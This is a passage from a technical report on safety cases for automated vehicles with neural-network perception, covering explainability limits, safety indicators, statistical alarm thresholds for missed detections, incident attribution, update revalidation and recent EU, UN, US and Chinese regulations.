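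Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue more generally against such explanations. They reason that if a second model matched the black box completely, people could read the second model and there would be no black box left. An explanation of a true black box must therefore be unfaithful, or nobody knows whether it is faithful. They would rather have qualified experts verify the system's outputs.

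This goes too far if it means no explanation can be tested. When an explanation names a particular cause, engineers can change that cause and see whether the output changes, as in the mutation tests the National Academies recommend. But preferring verification makes sense for G7, the claim about how rarely the detector breaks its contract.

### The case for partial readability

Developers need not avoid hybrid systems because of these problems. Reading the controller can, for example, help them find gaps in the rules or trace faults after an accident. The paper on misleading plots even recommends one kind of hybrid, in which a black box prepares the inputs and an interpretable model makes the predictions. That advice works best if people can check the prepared inputs against reality. Otherwise, the design has the same weakness as the 19-neuron controller.

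*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) goes further and argues that some leakage is useful. People can rarely name everything that matters for a task, so a model restricted to named concepts will often be inaccurate. In one test of identifying bird species from photographs, a model restricted to 22 named concepts was right 48% of the time. A second model, which could also use 500 unnamed features, was right 73% of the time and recognised the concepts almost as well.

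The second model also responded properly when someone corrected its concepts, because its training included an extra penalty for wrong answers when it received the true concept values. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two separately trained copies of the restricted model shared. Without the extra penalty, they shared 2.0.

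This is good evidence that the second model uses its named concepts sensibly, but not that those concepts explain most of its decisions, because 500 small weights can add up to a large effect and the extra accuracy must come mainly from information outside the 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that users cannot fully reconstruct such a model's reasoning, and considers it a legitimate concern that leakage may help a model learn accidental patterns, but does not try to answer that concern.

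The accuracy argument is persuasive for vehicles. No existing interpretable detector finds cars as well as a neural network does, and a vehicle that misses more cars is more dangerous even if people understand it better. A rule that every part must be interpretable could therefore cause deaths. Developers should be free to use unnamed features, provided the safety case treats and tests them as part of the black box.

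### Eight questions for a review

A reviewer can put these questions to the developer and record any worrying answer as a defeater:

| Question | Answer that should cause concern |
|---|---|
| 1. Which components does the word "interpretable" or "verified" cover? | "The vehicle", or a percentage of decisions with no figure for the share of dangerous errors |
| 2. What does each input to the controller mean, and how do testers measure its true value? | The inputs are learned features without names or units |
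| 3. Did anyone train or tune the controller on perception's outputs? | Yes, and nobody has tested for leakage |
| 4. How does the vehicle drive when the controller receives true values instead of perception's estimates? | Worse than before, or nobody has tried |
| 5. What happens when engineers remove or scramble the named inputs? | The driving hardly changes |
| 6. When the case gives a cause for a decision, what happened when someone changed that cause? | Nobody changed it, but the explanation looks sensible |
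| 7. Could the inputs behind each plot or explanation occur on the road? | The procedure generates its own combinations, and nobody has checked them |
| 8. Which goals lose support if the reviewer ignores all the evidence about readability? | The goal that limits how often perception breaks its contract |

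## Keeping the case valid after release

The evidence for G7, the claim that the detector rarely breaks its contract, comes from recordings made before the vehicle's release. After release, both the traffic and the vehicle's software change. ISO 21448 therefore requires developers to monitor vehicles in the field. According to Betschinske and colleagues, this includes checking whether the estimate of remaining risk at release was accurate.

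### Indicators attached to claims

UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators (SPIs) for this purpose and defines them as performance metrics that relate specifically to safety. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) warns that such a general definition tempts developers to include other measurements, such as how smoothly the vehicle takes corners. Developers can avoid this by naming, for each indicator, the claim that may be false if it crosses its threshold.

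Wagner and Carlan distinguish lagging indicators, such as crashes and near hits, from leading ones, such as perception failure rates, which may predict harm before it happens. Lagging indicators belong to claims near the top of the safety case and leading ones to claims further down. For the stopped car, they could look like this:

| Claim | Indicator | Kind | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1: few crashes | Collisions with stopped cars | Lagging | A count above what L allows |
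| G4: the tracker reports the car by 60 metres if the detector keeps its contract | Later reports although the detector kept its contract | Leading | One |
| G6: the brakes perform as the proof assumes | Hard braking weaker than the assumed 4 m/s² | Leading | One |
| G7: the detector rarely breaks its contract | Hazardous sequences of misses | Leading | A count above what the budget allows |

The thresholds differ because G4 comes from a calculation that permits no exceptions, so a single late report disproves it. G7 permits some failures, which count against it only if there are too many.

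The developer needs leading indicators because crashes are too rare to give a timely warning. If L is one crash per million hours, a fleet of 1,000 vehicles driving ten hours a day would take 500 days to reach five expected crashes. But a leading indicator is useful only if it predicts harm, so Wagner and Carlan recommend continually comparing predictions with what happens.

A "live" safety case includes indicators that can show when a claim is false. Its claims link to the latest test results and fleet data. Software checks the claims against that evidence and automatically flags the parts of the argument affected by a change to the system. If an indicator shows that a claim is false, the developer has to find the cause and correct the system or the argument, and may have to ground the fleet in the meantime.

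### Choosing an alarm level

Suppose the budget allows one hazardous sequence of misses per 10,000 encounters with a stopped car, which is about the rate in the ISCaP calculation. This rate is too high for a driverless vehicle without a backup, but it keeps the numbers small.

1. In 50,000 encounters, a detector that meets the budget produces at most five hazardous sequences on average. At 80 encounters an hour, the fleet needs 625 hours of driving to collect them.
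2. The count varies by chance. If the sequences occur independently and at a constant rate, it follows a Poisson distribution, which ISO 21448 also uses in its example of a statistical test.
3. With an average of five, the probability of ten or more is about 3%. Ten is therefore a reasonable alarm level.

A count below ten does not show that the detector meets its budget, because a detector with twice the permitted rate would still produce such a count about 46% of the time. At three times the permitted rate, the chance falls to 7%. To support the budget with 95% confidence, the fleet would have to record at most one hazardous sequence in the 50,000 encounters. A count of two to nine neither supports the claim nor gives a strong reason to reject it.

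The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of batches checked. A developer who checks 12 separate batches of 50,000 encounters has about a 32% chance of at least one alarm, even if the detector exactly meets its budget. Clustering makes false alarms more likely. If hazardous sequences always came in pairs, for example because two vehicles passed the same unusual car, the chance of a false alarm in one batch would rise from 3% to 11%. Before acting on an alarm, engineers should check how many separate cars and places the ten sequences involve. If all ten involve one car on a trailer, the overall rate may be within budget, but the developer has found a triggering condition.

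### Misses that nobody notices

These calculations assume that the fleet records every hazardous sequence. But a detector that misses a car doesn't record the miss, and if the car drives off in time to avoid a collision, nothing else reveals the error.

Suppose the developer sees only 40% of the fleet's hazardous sequences. A detector that produces these sequences at twice the permitted rate will produce ten on average, but the developer will see an average of only four, and the chance of an alarm will fall from 54% to less than 1%. The true rate would have to be five times the permitted rate for the developer to see ten on average.

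Some popular leading indicators share this weakness. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises a European Commission paper from October 2026 that tested indicators on recordings containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The AUROC for separating crashes from normal driving was 0.883 for distance to the vehicle ahead and 0.832 for time to collision. Those are good scores, but an automated vehicle may calculate both quantities from its own perception. If its detector misses the car ahead, the vehicle won't record that the car is close.

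Developers can find more of the misses in several ways:

- **Later frames.** If the detector first reports a stationary car at 30 metres, software can check the earlier frames to see whether the car was already there at 80. This finds late detections but not cars that the detector never finds.
- **An independent sensor.** A radar echo in the lane without a matching LiDAR box is a possible miss. It may also be a metal plate in the road, so someone has to check. Conditions that disturb both sensors will still hide some misses.
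- **Offline relabelling.** People, or a larger network that is too slow to run in the vehicle, label the recordings again. They can use the whole recording, including frames from after the vehicle passed the car.

Relabelling should cover a random sample of encounters as well as the suspicious ones, because only a random sample shows what share the other methods catch. If the random sample contains 20 hazardous sequences and the automatic checks had flagged eight, they catch roughly 40%. The developer can then lower the alarm level, because with an expected count of two instead of five, six or more would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But at one sequence per 10,000 encounters, finding 20 means relabelling about 200,000 encounters, so people can't do all the work by hand. If a network does most of the relabelling, people need to check a sample of its labels, since a network trained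 on the same data as the detector may overlook the same cars.

### Assigning an incident to perception or control

After a collision, the developer has to know which claim failed. The Tempe investigators relied on the system's record of its classifications and predictions. For the stopped-car vehicle, a useful record contains:

- the version of each software component;
- every list of boxes from the detector, including empty ones, with the time of each frame and the time the list arrived;
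- the tracker's list, with the number of consecutive misses for each car;
- the distance and speed that the braking rule used, and its command;
- any override by a run-time monitor;
- the vehicle's actual speed and deceleration;
- the raw sensor data from the period around the incident, so that people can establish where the other car really was.

Most of this data takes little space. At four bytes per number, recording 20 boxes of ten numbers each, ten times a second, takes about 30 megabytes an hour. A LiDAR that records four numbers for each of a million points a second produces nearly 60 gigabytes an hour. The vehicle can therefore save the interface data continuously and the raw data only around suspicious events and at random moments. Without the random samples, there would be no raw data for relabeling misses that raised no suspicion.

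Investigators can then ask whether the detector kept its contract, and whether the collision still happens when they replay the encounter with the true positions as input:

| Contract kept? | Collision with true inputs? | Where the cause lies | Claims to re-examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Perception | G7 |
| Yes | Yes | Controller or brakes | G2, G5 and G6 |
| No | Yes | Both, separately | G7, and G2, G5 and G6 |
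| Yes | No | The combination: the contract permits an error that the controller cannot tolerate | G3 and G4 |

The original contract for the stopped car would have led to the last result, because it allowed the tracker to add the car to its list too late. The detector and the tracker would both have met their specifications. A developer who recorded this as a perception failure might retrain the network and leave the mistake in the contract.

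Once the replayed vehicle brakes earlier than the real one did, the recording no longer shows what its sensors would have seen. Investigators then have to calculate that from a model of the vehicle, which is fairly easy when it brakes behind a stopped car but much harder when other drivers would have reacted.

Developers also need to document the interface. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to list every input and sensed variable, define its working range and describe how it affects the system's behaviour. This is much easier for a readable controller than for an end-to-end system. In a paper for the UN's working group on automated driving, Japan lists reproducibility and root-cause analysis after accidents among the difficulties with end-to-end systems. Recording the interface solves only part of the problem, because the record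 can show that the detector missed the car but not why.

### What each update invalidates

| Change | Evidence that remains valid | Evidence to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Proof of the braking rule and tracker calculation, if the interface and its timing are unchanged | Detector tests (G7), the monitor's catch rate and the total (G8) |
| Changed controller | Recorded detector outputs, if the network and its conditions are unchanged | Proof, code check, tracker calculation and contract, then the comparison of the recorded outputs with the new contract |
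| Larger operating area | Proof, where its assumptions about brakes, slopes and traffic still hold | Hazard analysis, detector tests in the new conditions and the share of each condition in the budget |

After the detector is retrained, the conditional claim about the controller still holds because it covers any detector that meets the contract. The old evidence that the detector meets the contract no longer applies, even if the new detector has a better average score. Suppose the old detector broke the contract in 50 of 500,000 stored encounters and the new one breaks it in 40. If the old detector handled 25 of those 40 correctly, the update has fixed 35 failures and introduced 25 new ones. The developer should look for a common cause among the 25 before releasing the update. The stored encounters are useful for this comparison only if neither detector was trained on them.

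A monitor's catch rate no longer holds either, because the new network may fail on different cars. The engineers also need to check the timing. If a larger network delivers its boxes 0.3 seconds later, the vehicle travels another six metres at 20 m/s before it receives them. Under the repaired contract, the car would then join the tracker's list at 58 metres instead of 64, which is too late.

To collect new evidence without exposing anyone to the new network, the developer can run it in the vehicles while the controller still uses the old one. But a limit as strict as 1 in 80 million encounters would require three million hours of new testing for every network, so a developer who retrains every month could never support that limit by direct testing.

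A Dutch proposal from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would regulate AI in vehicles through organisational processes such as change control and monitoring, so authorities would not have to re-approve each model update. This would spare developers repeated paperwork, but the safety case would still need the tests.

When engineers change the controller, they can repeat the proof and the tracker calculation from the new code, but the old detector tests may no longer cover the contract. Suppose they raise the top speed from 20 to 22 m/s. With the sample RSS values and the one-metre allowance for position error, the vehicle now needs about 72 metres to stop instead of 60, and it travels almost 18 metres while waiting for the tracker's two reports. The contract must therefore start at about 90 metres instead of 80. Although the network hasn't changed, G7 has no support until someone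 tests the network between 80 and 90 metres. If the developer kept the detector's outputs at those distances, this may require only a new analysis of old recordings.

**Expanding the operating area.** A detector can exceed its budget in a new city even if it performs exactly as before in every condition. Suppose it produces 0.5 hazardous sequences per 10,000 encounters on dry roads and eight in light rain:

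| | Share of encounters in light rain | Hazardous sequences per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Present city | 5% | 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 8 = 0.875 |
| New city | 15% | 0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 8 = 1.625 |

The limit is one, so the vehicle meets its budget in the first city and exceeds it in the second. The calculation also assumes that both rates stay the same in the new city, which may have different cars, steeper roads or more crowded streets. The developer has to test that assumption and search again for triggering conditions.

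Hardware updates can have similar effects. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to notify the approval authority of changes to the sensing components or how they are installed, and subjects those changes to further assessment. For valet parking, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) also requires a process for assessing planned changes to the operational design domain.

### Legal duties in service

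The EU rules, published on EUR-Lex, are in force. Manufacturers must notify authorities without delay of any collision that happens while the automated system is engaged and causes an injury needing medical assistance, an airbag deployment or damage above a threshold. They must report other serious events, such as driving outside the operational design domain, within one month. Every year, they must also show that performance on the road is consistent with the assessment made before market introduction.

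The annual duty comes closest to checking the claims in a safety case, but the reporting rules don't specify a statistical test or an alarm level for it. They also focus on events a manufacturer can notice. A missed car that drove away in time may never be reported, so a developer can meet these duties and still have no reliable figure for G7.

Similar rules are coming elsewhere. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules on 24 June 2026 that require a safety case, a safety management system, and continuous monitoring and reporting in service. *Automated Driving Systems* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) quotes a session report that says the draft rules rely more on these requirements than on strict pass/fail tests.

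The UN rules exist in two versions, and neither automatically binds every country:

- **UN Regulation No. 185** covers the approval of vehicles under a 1958 agreement. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July 2026, and the regulation takes effect after six months unless more than one-fifth of them object. The earliest date is therefore the end of January 2027.
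- **Global Technical Regulation No. 26** falls under a 1998 agreement, to which the United States belongs. As NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains, each party is expected to start a national process to adopt all or part of such a regulation, and must give written notice if it cannot.

An official guidance document on both is due for adoption in March 2027. A second phase of UN work, with draft proposals due by January 2029, will consider leading metrics, data storage and end-to-end systems. Consumer Reports (2026), in its comments to NHTSA on the draft global regulation, warned that safety cases need independent evaluation. Reports from the road need it too, since the manufacturer decides how hard to look for misses.

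In the United States, NHTSA is collecting comments until 31 July 2027 on new voluntary guidance that may include chapters on safety cases and monitoring after deployment. It has also asked to renew its mandatory incident reporting for three years, in a form it describes as streamlined and more focused on safety-critical information. China published a mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later.
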